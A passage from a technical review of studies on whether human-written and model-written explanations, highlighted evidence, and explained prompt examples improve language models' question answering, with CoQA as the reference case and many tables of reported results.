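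Some evidence suggests that knowledge helps by itself. On the 59 questions whose explanations were informative but didn't leak the answer, accuracy was between 69% and 74% once training included at least 10% of the explanations. QuaRTz, a dataset about how one quantity affects another, provides better evidence because its supporting statements were written so that they wouldn't reveal the answer. One question asks whether a box of feathers would be lighter or heavier than a box of bricks. Its supporting statement says that the denser of two substances weighs more when their volumes are equal. The model still has to identify the denser material and apply the rule.

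T5 scored 70.9% on QuaRTz from the questions alone. With the explanatory statements added to the input, it scored 67.9% after training on 5% of them, 71.5% after 30% and 81.5% after all of them. So explanations that don't leak the answer can help considerably, but here the model had to train on many of them first.

These gains depend on having a human explanation for each new question. When Sun and colleagues trained T5 to write the explanations and used its explanations in both training and testing, accuracy was only 44% to 46%. Models trained with human explanations also depended on them. After training with all the shuffled ECQA explanations, T5 scored only 38.1% when tested without one.

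### Two model families on five datasets

Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, covered more datasets and compared two model families of similar size, T5-base and BART-base. They added ComVE, which asks which of two sentences goes against common sense, and used two versions of CoS-E, with three and five answer options. When the models saw explanations in both training and testing, accuracy rose in every case:

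| Dataset | T5 without | T5 with | Error removed | BART without | BART with | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 57.2 | 98.9 | 97% | 42.8 | 90.1 | 83% |
| CoS-E, five options | 60.8 | 80.3 | 50% | 44.3 | 70.0 | 46% |
| CoS-E, three options | 69.5 | 87.8 | 60% | 51.2 | 79.0 | 57% |
| e-SNLI | 90.7 | 98.1 | 80% | 88.8 | 97.8 | 80% |
| ComVE | 88.0 | 94.9 | 58% | 81.2 | 86.4 | 28% |

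BART started lower and gained more points than T5 on four of the five datasets. But giving the rationale removed at least as large a share of T5's errors on all of them, apart from a negligible difference on e-SNLI. So which family benefited more depends on the measure. These are also single scores with no spread across seeds, so the smaller differences between families may be noise.

The results are less favourable for models trained without explanations. On e-SNLI, adding explanations only at test time cut T5's accuracy from 90.7% to 67.6% and BART's from 88.8% to 65.8%. On ComVE, T5 fell from 88.0% to 52.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two sentences. ECQA was the main exception, where T5 rose from 57.2% to 74.6% and BART rose by one point.

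Yao and colleagues combined the two tests into a single score for each set of explanations:

score = (trained and tested with explanations − baseline) + (explanations only at test time − baseline)

For T5 on e-SNLI, this gives 0.074 − 0.231 = −0.157. The e-SNLI and ComVE explanations have negative scores with both model families, so they rank as the least helpful. But the negative part of the score comes entirely from models being given an unfamiliar kind of input. With training, the same explanations removed most of T5's remaining errors. Yao and colleagues suggest that negation is part of the difficulty, since explanations of why two sentences are unrelated or contradictory are often phrased as negative statements. They did not test this directly.

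They also varied the amount of training data for T5 on ECQA and three-option CoS-E, averaging over three seeds. A small amount brought most of the benefit, and when they then withheld the explanations, the models did worse than the baseline. Yao and colleagues conclude that the models learned to rely on the explanations but did not learn the knowledge in them. That also fits with leakage, which they did not control for. Learning to look for the answer in an explanation takes few examples and explains how T5 could get 98.9% on ECQA.

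Recent general-purpose models might handle explanations better without special training, because they have learned to follow many kinds of instructions. Neither study can show whether they do, because T5-base and BART-base are small models from several generations ago.

### Marked evidence in long documents

The best recent evidence comes from documents much longer than CoQA's passages. *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has 1,124 questions about 273 PDF documents with text, tables and charts, which average 51 pages and nearly 25,000 tokens. Thirteen annotators marked the pages containing the evidence and the relevant regions on them, and wrote short statements of the facts each region shows. The questions are separate and not part of a conversation.

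Feng and colleagues gave this evidence to four models in stages, first the correct pages, then the regions and finally the written facts. The correct pages helped the weaker model more, raising accuracy by 11.6 points for Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model from Alibaba, and by 4.1 points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. These models scored 51.4% and 70.5% in the main results, where they had the whole document, so the gains removed roughly 24% of Qwen's errors and 14% of Claude's.

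Marking the region on the page added little. All four models improved most when given the written facts. With them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 92.0%, and Ministral3-8B, a small open model that scored 36.2% in the main results, reached 78.6%. Feng and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is extracting facts from the page. Their review of almost 200 errors supports this, because models that had found the right place often misread a table, a chart or the text.

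However, some of the improvement may come from leakage. If a question asks for one figure from a chart, a written statement of what the chart shows will usually contain that figure. The facts therefore resemble the written explanations in ECQA more than the highlights in CoQA. The gains from the correct pages better show the value of pointing to evidence, because those pages were already part of the model's input.

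Hussain, Dakle and colleagues (2023), in *Towards leveraging LLMs for Conditional QA*, tested several sizes of T5 and the related UL2 model on questions whose answers depend on a person's circumstances. The supporting documents average 106 lines. Adding the lines that people had marked as the rationale to the input greatly improved answers that had to be copied from the document, but made little difference to "yes" and "no" answers.

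Their baseline had no document, so this isn't purely the benefit of being shown where to look. Without the document, a model can still guess "yes" or "no", but it can hardly quote the text. Hussain and colleagues also tried selecting lines with an automatic search, which found only 39% of the marked lines even when it selected ten. T5-XXL, the largest T5, scored 35 F1 with seven selected lines and 40 without any, so giving a model text that misses most of the evidence can be worse than giving it none.

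*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to separate these effects. Each model answers the same questions with no evidence, with the full text, and with the correct evidence alone. The share of the possible benefit that the model gets from the full text is then

share recovered = (full text − no evidence) / (evidence alone − no evidence)

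Suppose two models both gain 0.30 from the full text, but one would gain 0.40 from the evidence alone and the other 0.80. The first has recovered 75% of the possible benefit and the second only 38%, so the first has little more to gain from having the evidence marked.

### Why CoQA should leave less to gain

A simple model of reading shows when highlights should matter. Suppose a reader finds the right evidence with probability p. It answers correctly with probability a when it has the evidence and with probability b when it doesn't. Without a highlight, its expected score is pa + (1 − p)b. With one, it always has the evidence, so its score is a, and the difference is

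gain = (1 − p)(a − b)

A highlight therefore helps most when the reader often misses the evidence but can make good use of it after finding it. With invented values of p = 0.6, a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, the gain is 28 points. For a reader with p = 0.97, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the gain is about 2 points.

The results from DocScope roughly fit this pattern. When working from the whole document, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 9.9% of the evidence pages and Qwen3-VL-235B missed 23.0%. They gained 4.1 and 11.6 points when given the correct pages, roughly half the percentage of pages each had missed. This is only a rough check, because one question can have several evidence pages, and giving a model the correct pages also removes distracting ones.

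Carton and colleagues found a similar pattern with shorter texts. BERT did better on MultiRC when it saw only the highlights, but slightly worse on FEVER, where it already scored about 90% with the full text.

CoQA's passages average about 270 words, which any current model can read in full. In tests by Alushi and colleagues, Llama 3 8B scored 28.9 F1 without the passage and 83.9 with it. If the highlight alone would raise the score to the human level of 88.8, it would add only about five points, because the ordinary passage already provides 92% of the improvement from 28.9 to 88.8. The gain could be larger, since the human score isn't a strict ceiling, or smaller, since some of the model's errors have nothing to do with finding the evidence.

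Stronger models have even less to gain from highlights. On the official test set, the BERT-large baseline scored 81.4, while the single model from Ju and colleagues scored 90.4 without highlights at test time. That model also scored 89.2 on Reddit and science passages, which were absent from its training data. Giving models CoQA's highlights therefore seems most likely to raise a weak model's score by several points and a strong model's by one or two. This estimate comes from other datasets, and a direct experiment could prove it wrong.

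Such an experiment would have to keep the whole passage in the input and mark the highlight in it, because a reader given only "She was turning 80" can't tell who "she" is. Pirenne and colleagues added the sentence that identifies the person whenever their evidence contained only a pronoun, but CoQA's annotators had no such rule.

The wording of the highlight could also inflate the gain. In CoQA, the same person chose the highlight and edited it into one of the answers used for scoring. A model given the highlight can copy its wording and so raise its F1 even on questions it would have answered correctly without it. Comparing the gain on "yes" and "no" answers, where phrasing matters less, with the gain on other answers would help show how much of the gain comes from copied wording.

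An average over all questions might hide a larger benefit on the difficult ones. In the *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report*, rationales improved ROUGE-L, a measure of text overlap from 0 to 1, by 0.085 on inputs that another model had judged to need reasoning, and by only 0.023 on the rest. The task was different and the rationales were chain-of-thought, but CoQA may also mix questions that need reasoning with questions that don't. Its counting questions are hard for a different reason, since a model that can't count three visitors will get "How many?" wrong even if the rationale names them.

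## Training on written explanations

A highlight shows a model where the answer is. A written explanation can also include a step that the passage leaves to the reader, such as counting Jessica's visitors. A model trained on enough explanations might learn to take such steps, and so answer new questions better without help from a person.

CoQA has no written explanations, and no published experiment appears to have trained models for conversational question answering on explanations written by people. The evidence comes from related tasks. In most recent work, a language model wrote the explanations, which costs far less than paying people to write them.

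### What the model learns to write

In ordinary training, a model receives the passage, the earlier turns and the question "How many?", and learns to write "Three". In training on explanations, it also learns to write "Annie, Melanie and Josh are all coming, which makes three people", either before or after the answer.

A model that explains before answering a new question can work in steps, but one mistake in the explanation can lead to a wrong answer. A model that answers first can stop there, so it can be as fast as a model trained on answers alone. Any explanation it then gives comes too late to influence the answer, so explanations can help only by changing the model during training.

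Both orders normally use the same loss, averaged over every token in the target:

loss = −(1/(E + A)) × [Σ log p(explanation token) + Σ log p(answer token)]

E and A are the numbers of tokens in the explanation and the answer, and p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. If the explanation has 99 tokens and the answer has one, the answer carries 1% of the weight. The model can then reduce its loss a lot by imitating the explanations, even if it learns little about the answers.

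### Large gains in maths, losses elsewhere

Zhu and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They trained Meta's open model LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, none of them conversational. GPT-3.5 wrote explanations for 20,000 training examples per task, and the team kept only those that led to the correct answer and placed each one before the answer.

Training on explanations lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks compared with training on answers alone. It raised accuracy by more than 40 points on each of the four sets of maths problems, including 50.9 points on GSM8K, and by less on two sets of science exam questions. On QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy fell by 9.2 points, or by 4.7 after a search for better training settings. On CR, a sentiment task, it fell by only 0.2 points, which could easily be noise.

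One of the paper's examples suggests why maths is different. James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. A model that explains first can write down 6 pages, then 12 pages a week, then 624 pages a year. A model trained only on answers has to produce 624 directly. Most CoQA questions have no such intermediate results. For example, a model asked how old Jessica is only has to find the number in the passage.

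Zhu and colleagues examined 100 questions that the model got wrong only after training on explanations. In 57 cases its explanation was illogical, in 18 it missed the point, and in 23 it merely restated the question. In the other two, the answer didn't follow from the explanation. On three of the tasks, the team also replaced the explanations with meaningless tokens of about the same length. Accuracy returned to its level with training on answers alone, so the content of the explanations had lowered accuracy, not the extra length. Qwen-7B and LLaMA-2-13B also lost accuracy on some tasks, as did LLaMA-2 when stronger models wrote the explanations.

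The team also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed on the most common answer as the model's confidence. They then sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and computed

calibration error = Σ (group's share of the questions) × |group's accuracy − group's average confidence|

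If a model is 90% confident about a group of questions but gets only 70% right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 20 points for that group. Explanations reduced the calibration error on 12 of the 18 tasks, including at least five where accuracy did not improve. Across all tasks, larger gains in accuracy went with larger gains in calibration (a correlation of 0.97), and the fitted line implies that calibration gets worse only if accuracy drops by more than about six points. Part of this correlation may be arithmetic. If a model's ten samples always agree, its confidence is 100% and its calibration error equals its error rate, so any rise in accuracy lowers the calibration error by the same amount.

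Harder tasks gained more. Zhu and colleagues fitted a line to the results, using the accuracy of the model trained on answers alone as a measure of difficulty:

change in accuracy = 0.673 − 0.803 × accuracy without explanations

(The paper prints a plus sign, but its graph slopes the other way, and a plus would predict gains of at least 67 points on every task.) By this line, explanations help if the model would otherwise score below about 84%, and lower the score by about five points if it would otherwise be 90%. But the line is a weak basis for predictions about CoQA. The four maths datasets strongly influence it, and a task with a high baseline has little room to gain in any case. When the team measured difficulty by the length of GPT-3.5's explanations instead, they found no significant relationship with the gain.

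### Reading comprehension and the weight of the answer

Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, studied tasks much closer to CoQA. They collected 34 Chinese datasets, gave Tencent's Hunyuan-turbo the correct answers, and had it generate about 250,000 explanations. They then trained four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

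Besides the two usual orders, they tried two ways of separating the answer from the explanation. In mixed training, some examples ask for the answer and others for the explanation, but the loss is still an average over all tokens. The other method, which they call Align, puts both versions of each question in the same batch and averages their losses separately:

loss = average loss per answer token + average loss per explanation token

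The answer now has the same weight as the explanation, however long the explanation is. On reading comprehension, where the model finds an answer in a passage, the F1 scores were as follows. The explanation-first models wrote an explanation before answering, while the others answered directly:

| Model size | Answers only | Explanation first | Answer first | Mixed | Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
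| 0.5B | 77.80 | 66.78 | 71.78 | 75.22 | 79.47 |
| 1.8B | 82.25 | 73.69 | 78.18 | 80.72 | 84.11 |
| 7B | 87.46 | 84.87 | 85.20 | 87.18 | 87.72 |
| 32B | 90.41 | 87.50 | 89.33 | 90.15 | 90.52 |

Only Align did better than training on answers alone. It gained 1.7 and 1.9 points with the two smaller models, cutting the error by 8% and 10%, but only 0.3 and 0.1 points with the larger ones. On the harder reading tasks, which also require common sense or logic, Align gained 6.2 and 8.6 points with the smaller models and less than one point with the larger ones.

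Each score is an average over three seeds, but the paper doesn't report how much scores varied between them. It reports Align's results twice, in the main comparison and in a test of different weights for the two losses. With equal weights, the 7B model's two scores on stance detection (judging whether a text supports or opposes something) are 94.51 and 94.05, while the baseline is 94.41. Gains of a few tenths of a point are therefore weak evidence of improvement for a model of this size.

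In a dialogue from one of the harder datasets, a man says his company finishes work at 4:30 on Thursdays and 5:00 on other days, and that he isn't sure about weekends with overtime. The question is when he finishes on Saturdays, and the correct choice is "uncertain". A 7B model trained with Align got this right when it answered directly. When it explained first, it reasoned that Saturdays without overtime must be like other days and chose 5:00. Shi and colleagues found that most such errors came from misunderstanding part of the text rather than faulty logic. A model that discusses the whole text has more chances to misread something than one that goes straight to the relevant sentence.

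Explanations also helped on types of task the models had not been trained on. On reading comprehension, the 0.5B model scored 28.2 after training on answers to other tasks and 39.4 after training on explanations as well. For the 7B model, the scores were 80.8 and 81.4. Shi and colleagues point out that the 7B model trained with explanations beat the untrained 72B model, which scored 80.0, but the 7B model trained on answers alone did too. These results come from single runs.

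### Explaining after the answer

The scores from Shi and colleagues favour answering first over explaining first at every size, although both orders did worse than leaving explanations out. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, had also found that it was better to answer first, but in their experiments both orders beat the baseline. They trained three small models on explanations that Mistral-7B wrote for three sets of multiple-choice common-sense questions, none of them conversational. The average gains over the three datasets, in points, were:

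| Model | Explanation first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 3.8 | 6.6 |

The baselines were between 57% and 77%, so there was more room to improve than on most of the tasks Shi and colleagues used. Explanations may also help more with common-sense questions because they can supply knowledge that the question lacks, whereas a reading comprehension passage already contains what the model needs. Differences in training and explanation length could matter too, and neither paper separates these causes.

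Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, went further and removed the answer from the loss. Each model saw a question and its answer but was trained only to predict the explanation that followed, which it had written itself. Ten open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters improved in 91% of the tests, which covered maths, science and general knowledge but no conversations. The average relative gain was 44% on the AMC maths competitions and 4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. The AMC gain is smaller in percentage points because no model originally got more than 29% right when answering directly.

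This seems to contradict Shi and colleagues, who found that learning the answers was essential, but the two studies made different comparisons. Sin and colleagues measured improvement over the original models, not over models trained on answers alone. Their result shows that a general-purpose model can improve without training on answers, but not that explanations help more than answers.

### Human explanations in six models

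The main evidence on human-written explanations is older. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained two sizes each of BART, T5 and GPT-2, with 140 to 774 million parameters. They used the human explanations from e-SNLI and ECQA, neither of which is conversational. The models learned to give the answer before the explanation, and their training data also included a copy of each question with only the answer. The results are averages over five seeds for e-SNLI and ten for ECQA.

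The effect on ordinary accuracy was small. The largest gain was 3.4 points, for T5-base with 1,000 ECQA questions. With all 7,598 questions, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.6 points for T5-large to a gain of 0.8 for BART-base. On e-SNLI, GPT-2-large gained about a point with small training sets and lost half a point with 100,000 examples. T5-base lost between 0.4 and 0.8 points at every size above 1,000 examples.

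Ross and colleagues mainly studied robustness, meaning whether a model still answers correctly when a misleading shortcut is available. In e-SNLI's training data, for instance, the word "sleeping" often appears in examples labeled "contradiction", so a model may learn to rely on that word. They tested the models on questions where such shortcuts give the wrong label. Training on explanations raised GPT-2-medium's accuracy on these questions by 3.6 points with 1,000 training examples but lowered it by 1.4 points with 50,000. T5-base lost between 1.7 and 3.5 points with 2,500 examples or more. Within each model family, the larger model generally gained more or lost less, but size didn't predict the effect across families.

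The content of the explanations also mattered. ECQA has separate explanations of why the right option is right and why the others are wrong. With 1,000 training questions, the first kind raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.2 points, while the second lowered it by 4.1. The second kind still lowered accuracy when cut to the same maximum length.

ECQA's human-written explanations cover the same common-sense questions as one of the three datasets Wadhwa and colleagues used, which allows a rough comparison with explanations written by a model. Ross and colleagues used the human explanations, Wadhwa and colleagues used Mistral's, and both teams trained models to answer before explaining. With the human explanations and the full training set, no model gained more than 0.8 points. With Mistral's explanations, GPT-2 gained 7.8 points, Phi-1.5 gained 4.8 and Gemma-2B gained 4.1. Mistral's explanations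 may have been easier to learn from, but the training procedures also differed. GPT-2's baseline was 63% for Wadhwa and colleagues, while the larger of the two GPT-2 models that Ross and colleagues trained reached only 52%. To show which kind of explanation is better, an experiment would have to train the same model on each with the same settings.

### Why GPT-2 gained more than BERT

Differences between model families were clearer in a study of conversations. In *Leveraging Machine-Generated Rationales to Facilitate Social Meaning Detection in Conversations*, Dutt, Wu and colleagues (2024) had models label what a speaker was doing in one turn of a dialogue. Two datasets covered emotions, and two covered ways of resisting persuasion, such as questioning a charity's honesty. ChatGPT wrote explanations of the speaker's intention, assumptions and implied meaning.

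Here the models didn't work unaided, since they received ChatGPT's explanation with every test example. The task was also classification, not question answering. The scores are F1 averaged over the possible labels and over three seeds, with all three kinds of explanation:

| Dataset | BERT without | BERT with | GPT-2 without | GPT-2 with | T5 without | T5 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB (bargaining) | 66.7 | 67.0 | 60.0 | 66.0 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
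| P4G (charity appeals) | 50.6 | 53.2 | 35.7 | 50.1 | 48.8 | 53.4 |
| Friends (emotions) | 40.9 | 46.2 | 26.5 | 45.5 | 39.8 | 43.8 |
| IEMOCAP (emotions) | 40.7 | 40.4 | 35.3 | 39.7 | 42.8 | 44.2 |

On average, GPT-2 gained 11 points, T5 nearly three and BERT two. The gains were significant on all four datasets for GPT-2, on three for T5 and only on Friends for BERT. T5's three include IEMOCAP, where it did best with the speaker's intention alone.

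GPT-2 started well behind BERT on every dataset and ended about one to three points behind. Its larger gains from explanations largely reflect its lower baseline, so these figures don't show that it was better at using them.

Explanations helped models more on new kinds of conversation. Dutt and colleagues trained models on one dataset and tested them on the other dataset for the same task, with varying amounts of extra training. The full set of explanations gave significant improvements in 74% of these tests, compared with 57% when training and test data came from the same dataset. This suggests that explanations could help models with CoQA's Reddit and science passages, which are absent from its training data.

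### What might carry over to CoQA

One study, *Regularization Through Reasoning* (Shah, Cogill and colleagues, 2025), used CoQA's conversations and written explanations to train Mistral-7B to rate how natural, complete and relevant replies are. Other language models wrote the ratings and the explanations, and the loss covered both. After one pass through the CoQA data, the average squared error of the naturalness ratings on CoQA was 0.0211 with or without explanations. When the model trained on a mixture of six datasets, explanations reduced this error on CoQA from 0.0194 to 0.0139. Rating a reply is a different skill from finding an answer in a passage, so these results are weak evidence of how explanations affect CoQA scores.

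Long explanations should also outweigh short answers when a model learns to write CoQA's highlights as text, because the problem comes from the loss and not from the task. For "How many?", the target would contain several sentences of evidence and a one-word answer. Giving the answer its own loss and placing it first would be sensible precautions.

A model that copies highlights may make different kinds of error from those that Zhu and colleagues reported. It can choose the wrong sentence, but it can't write an illogical explanation, which was the most common fault they found.

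Human explanations may also differ in form from those in the recent studies. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025), for example, instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash to explain the answers to yes/no questions about passages without using "yes", "no" or any synonym, whereas ECQA's human annotators began their explanations with the correct option. A model trained on such annotations to explain before answering learns to choose its answer in the opening words, before giving any reasons.

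None of the question-answering experiments tested questions that depend on earlier turns, as questions in CoQA often do. To explain the answer to "Who?" after a turn about three visitors, a person would have to mention that the question refers to those visitors. Training a model to write such explanations might help it answer very short questions, especially if it is a small model that often loses track of the conversation.

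## Putting explained examples in the prompt

Training a model on explanations takes thousands of them, whereas a prompt needs only a few, which a person can write in an hour.

### A prompt with and without an explanation

A prompt with examples puts one or more solved cases before the usual CoQA input of passage, earlier turns and new question, as laid out in *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2023). The solved case below uses a CoQA story about Cotton, a white kitten who lives above a barn, but its earlier turn and explanation are invented. The new question is the one about Jessica's visitors.

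| Part of the prompt | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Example: passage | The story about Cotton | The same |
| Example: earlier turn | Who is the story about? Cotton | The same |
| Example: question | Did she live alone? | The same |
| Example: explanation | None | "She" is Cotton, who shared her bed with her mother and five sisters. |
| Example: answer | No | No |
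| New case: passage and earlier turns | Jessica's birthday, up to the question about visitors | The same |
| New case: question | How many? | The same |
| What the model should write | Three | An explanation, then "Three" |

Prompts with and without an explanation differ by one sentence, but the model's output changes too. After an explained example, a model will usually write its own explanation before it answers. A gain in accuracy could therefore come from the human explanation in the prompt or from the model writing its own.

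Solved examples also show a model how to phrase its answers. Rangapur and Rangapur (2024), in *The Battle of LLMs*, asked five chatbots whether Cotton lived alone. All five replied "No, Cotton did not live alone", which is correct but has an F1 of only 29 against the human answer, "No". A single solved example, with or without an explanation, would probably have taught the chatbots to answer "No", so the baseline has to include the examples too.

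### Early results from 2022

*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) tested four large models of the time: Meta's OPT and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. One of the datasets, an adversarial version of HotpotQA, is fairly close to CoQA. Each of its questions requires facts from two paragraphs and also comes with two misleading paragraphs.

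Ye and Durrett wrote the explanations for these examples themselves. They had considered using the dataset's supporting sentences, but found them too long and often insufficient, for instance because a pronoun referred to something outside the sentence. CoQA's highlights, such as "she was turning 80", also contain pronouns that the highlighted text doesn't explain.

They also tried both orders, with the explanation before or after the answer. The figures are accuracies in percent, with human explanations on both datasets:

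| Model | HotpotQA, none | HotpotQA, explain first | HotpotQA, answer first | e-SNLI, none | e-SNLI, explain first | e-SNLI, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 49.7 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 44.0 | 39.3 | 43.4 |
| GPT-3 | 49.1 | 54.1 | 48.7 | 43.3 | 40.4 | 48.7 |
| InstructGPT | 53.2 | 58.2 | 51.5 | 56.8 | 41.8 | 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 77.7 | 82.4 | 77.2 | 69.1 | 75.6 | 69.4 |

On HotpotQA, all four models gained 3 to 5 points when they explained first, and none gained when they answered first. Both prompts contained human explanations, so the benefit seems to have come from the model writing an explanation before its answer. Scores varied between different sets of examples, with standard deviations of 2.3 to 6.5 points. No single gain is clearly larger than that variation, but the fact that all four models improved is some evidence of a benefit.

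The results on e-SNLI were nearly the reverse. Explaining first lowered the scores of three of the four models by between 3 and 15 points. Only text-davinci-002, the strongest model, did better on every dataset when it explained first. Its largest gain was 14.9 points, on artificial puzzles about who knows whom, while OPT lost 10.9 points on the same puzzles.

### Human explanations in four later models

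The most thorough recent study is the one by Dhaini and colleagues. They tested GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Llama (70B and 8B) and Mistral 7B, none of which is close to the best of late 2026. Every prompt contained six solved examples, and every score is an average over five runs. The explanations came from people, from the tested model itself, or from one of two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini. (GPT-4o mini was thus both a tested model and a source of explanations for all four.)

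None of the six benchmarks is conversational. Only ECQA and e-SNLI have human explanations, and the team used small samples of 310 questions from ECQA and 168 from e-SNLI. The other four cover sarcasm, true-or-false logic, judgments about causes, and school maths.

The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard deviations in brackets. The gains, in points, are measured against prompts with six unexplained examples:

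| Dataset and tested model | No explanations | Human explanations | Gain | GPT-4o mini's explanations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA, GPT-4o mini | 82.6 (0.6) | 81.4 (0.4) | −1.2 | 83.2 (0.4) | +0.6 |
| ECQA, Llama 70B | 83.2 (0.8) | 81.2 (12.2) | −2.0 | 85.9 (0.6) | +2.7 |
| ECQA, Llama 8B | 79.2 (0.3) | 80.6 (0.6) | +1.4 | 83.1 (0.6) | +3.9 |
| ECQA, Mistral 7B | 71.5 (0.8) | 65.9 (0.8) | −5.6 | 67.6 (0.5) | −3.9 |
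| e-SNLI, GPT-4o mini | 82.3 (1.1) | 81.1 (1.4) | −1.2 | 80.6 (1.6) | −1.7 |
| e-SNLI, Llama 70B | 73.5 (1.2) | 80.7 (1.8) | +7.2 | 72.2 (2.6) | −1.3 |
| e-SNLI, Llama 8B | 66.0 (4.6) | 67.8 (2.5) | +1.8 | 74.2 (1.1) | +8.2 |
| e-SNLI, Mistral 7B | 67.9 (1.7) | 60.9 (12.6) | −7.0 | 53.5 (0.9) | −14.4 |

On average, human explanations lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on ECQA and raised it by 0.2 on e-SNLI. Accuracy rose in three of the eight comparisons, and only two of those gains were clearly larger than the spread between runs. Llama 70B's gain on e-SNLI cut its errors by 27%. Llama 8B's gain on ECQA amounted to about four more correct answers. Mistral's loss on ECQA was as clear as either gain.

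On ECQA, Llama 70B's accuracy had a spread of 12.2 points with human explanations, but less than one point with no explanations or with GPT-4o mini's. Four runs at about 87% and one below 60% would produce the larger spread. If something like that happened, human explanations usually helped this model a little and occasionally made it fail badly.

Dhaini and colleagues conclude that explanations often improve accuracy on tasks of this kind, but their figures for human explanations don't support this. Their overall averages could mislead because they cover different datasets. Accuracy is 75.0% with human explanations, measured only on ECQA and e-SNLI, and 68.6% with unexplained examples, measured on six datasets. On ECQA and e-SNLI alone, the models averaged 75.8% without explanations.

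Model size doesn't explain which models gained. Dhaini and colleagues found larger gains for smaller models over all datasets and sources, but with human explanations, one of the two small models, Llama 8B, gained on both datasets, while the other, Mistral 7B, lost on both.

Machine-written explanations were better than human ones on ECQA and worse on e-SNLI. With o3-mini's explanations, Llama 70B's accuracy on e-SNLI fell from 73.5% to 43.5%. The instructions may partly explain the worse results on e-SNLI, where Dhaini and colleagues told both explaining models not to hint at the label, a rule the human annotators didn't have. Each example in these prompts already includes its answer, so answer leakage isn't a problem, and an explanation that avoids the label may just make the pattern harder to follow.

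The main advantage of machine-written explanations may be that more of them are available. In *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025), models did better with one human-explained example than with one machine-explained example, but they did best with five machine-explained ones.

### Examples drawn from the model's own errors

To choose examples, Dhaini and colleagues first had each model answer the questions with no examples in the prompt. They then drew six at random from the questions that model got wrong, on the theory that corrected mistakes would help it most. Examples drawn from questions the model had got right worked less well.

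The results are harder to generalise because the example questions are ones that a model failed, and some have debatable answers. A person writing a prompt would normally pick typical questions. One ECQA example asks which kind of house probably has old objects of historical interest in its attic. The correct option is "victorian house", but "older houses" is also an option. Explaining that answer means justifying a fine distinction, and a model may learn little from the explanation that applies to other questions.

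Each model's examples also came from its own errors. GPT-4o mini's ECQA examples came from the 22% of questions it failed, while Llama 8B's e-SNLI examples came from the 56% it failed. Differences between the models in the table therefore partly reflect differences between the examples.

On CoQA, this method would select many answers that were right but phrased differently from the human ones, like the chatbots' replies about Cotton. Correcting those would teach the model CoQA's style more than how to read a passage.

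Dhaini and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison, using the same six questions and answers with and without explanations. They chose these examples using two automatic scores of how well a model's own explanations matched its behaviour. Adding human explanations to the highest-scoring examples changed average accuracy by −3.0 and −1.3 points on ECQA, and by +2.5 and −0.9 points on e-SNLI. Mistral accounts for most of the 3.0-point loss on ECQA.

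### Swapped explanations

If a model uses the content of the explanations, giving it the wrong ones should hurt. Dhaini and colleagues kept the six questions and answers fixed and exchanged the explanations for others from the same dataset. They report the change from correctly matched explanations. Combining this with their scores for the same examples without explanations gives a fuller picture (accuracy in percent, averaged over the four models):

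| Explanations in the examples | ECQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 73.7 |
| Human, matched | 77.4 | 76.2 |
| Human, swapped | 77.6 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o mini's, matched | 77.0 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o mini's, swapped | 64.6 | 58.1 |

Swapping the human explanations so that they no longer matched their questions made no difference on ECQA but lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on e-SNLI. The explanations clearly affected the models' answers on e-SNLI, although matched ones had added only 2.5 points.

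Harm from a wrong explanation is weak evidence that the right one teaches a model anything. A swapped explanation often contradicts the answer beside it. In one of the logic prompts, an explanation concludes that an expression is true, and the answer that follows is the code for false. A model that continues this pattern has no reason to make its answer agree with its explanation. (GPT-4o mini still got the new question right in that case.)

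Dhaini and colleagues also paired example questions with explanations from a different dataset, using only machine-written ones. Accuracy fell by 8.1 points on ECQA, 11.3 on e-SNLI and 7.5 on average over all six benchmarks. In one case, the prompt for Llama 70B paired ECQA questions with explanations meant for e-SNLI. The new question was about what sanctions against a school seemed to do to its efforts to change. The model copied the mismatch in its examples, writing an explanation about a woman checking her baggage for a flight, and chose "avoid" instead of "ignore".

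Even matched human explanations can be wrong. In one e-SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a man "dressed for cooler weather" who is blowing leaves, and the second is the garbled "A man for cooler weather". The pair is labeled neutral, meaning the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. But the annotator wrote that the two descriptions are the same, which would support a different label.

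### Explanations or reasoning aloud?

The explained prompts in this study also told the model to write an explanation before its answer. The prompts with unexplained examples did not, so the gains combine two effects. The study includes a test of reasoning aloud by itself, in which the model received no examples and an instruction to think step by step. These are accuracies averaged over the four models:

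| Dataset | No examples | No examples, step by step | Six plain examples | Six examples explained by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 76.0 | 75.6 | 79.1 | 79.9 |
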